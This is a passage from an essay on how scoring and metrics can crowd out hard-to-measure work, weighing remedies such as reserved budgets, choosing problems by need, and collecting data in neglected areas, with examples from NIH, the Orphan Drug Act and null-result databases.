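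These arguments are convincing about what a score omits, but less convincing about whether scoring destroys it. A hospital can keep its patient interviews and also count the complaints in them, and the count may persuade the board to read the interviews. The loss is more likely when managers see only the total, or when value capture has gone far enough that they no longer want anything else. Interviewers also leave things out, and the detail that interviews capture doesn't help patients who are never interviewed.

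### Remedies that don't depend on scoring the results

Institutions can protect hard-to-score work without measuring what it achieves. They could reserve money for it, choose problems by need, or collect data where little exists.

A reserved budget is the most direct protection for work that is hard to score, since scored projects can't compete for the money. From the early 1990s until 2015, the US National Institutes of Health set aside about 10% of its budget for AIDS research. Effective combination treatment arrived in 1996, but drug companies, patient activists and earlier science also contributed a great deal, so it's unclear how much the set-aside achieved. The share also stayed much the same for two decades while other health needs changed. A reserve also controls only the amount set aside. If a hospital reserved posts for work on the wards, the analysts in them could still spend their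 time on whatever part of ward care was easiest to count.

Choosing by need means deciding which problem matters most before asking what AI can do about it. For diseases, funders can use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure related to the QALY. Turner and colleagues say the DALY was designed to measure how much healthy life people lose to each disease. It is also a score, but it helps funders choose the problem, and no program tests thousands of candidate solutions against it, so its flaws do less damage. The DALY would not help a transit agency with an unfair bus timetable, so the agency would have to ask passengers.

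The US Orphan Drug Act gives some evidence that rewards tied to need can redirect research. Since 1983 it has offered tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales to companies that develop drugs for diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies had brought only about ten such drugs to market in the previous decade, and regulators have approved hundreds since. Advances in genetics would have produced some of them anyway. Companies also learned to game even this simple count of patients by defining groups narrowly enough to qualify.

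Collecting data in neglected areas has the best evidence behind it. Research on proteins whose shapes were unknown grew faster after AlphaFold predicted those shapes, and studies that scanned the whole genome found valuable links to genes that scientists had ignored. Chauhan proposes collecting failures too, in databases of null results (studies that looked for an effect and didn't find one). Chauhan estimates that psychology papers report about 92% of hypotheses as successful, while only about 36% of the studies in one large replication project held up. An AI system that learns from the published record will therefore be too confident about which ideas work. These figures are better evidence of the problem than of the remedy, but the streetlight model offers the remedy some support, since researchers in it did better after learning of a failure than of a modest success.

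However, a hospital can't learn what good care is from more data. It could begin by reserving two of its ten analysts for questions chosen by patients and ward staff. Those analysts might spend their first year on interviews, before anyone decides whether a score would help.
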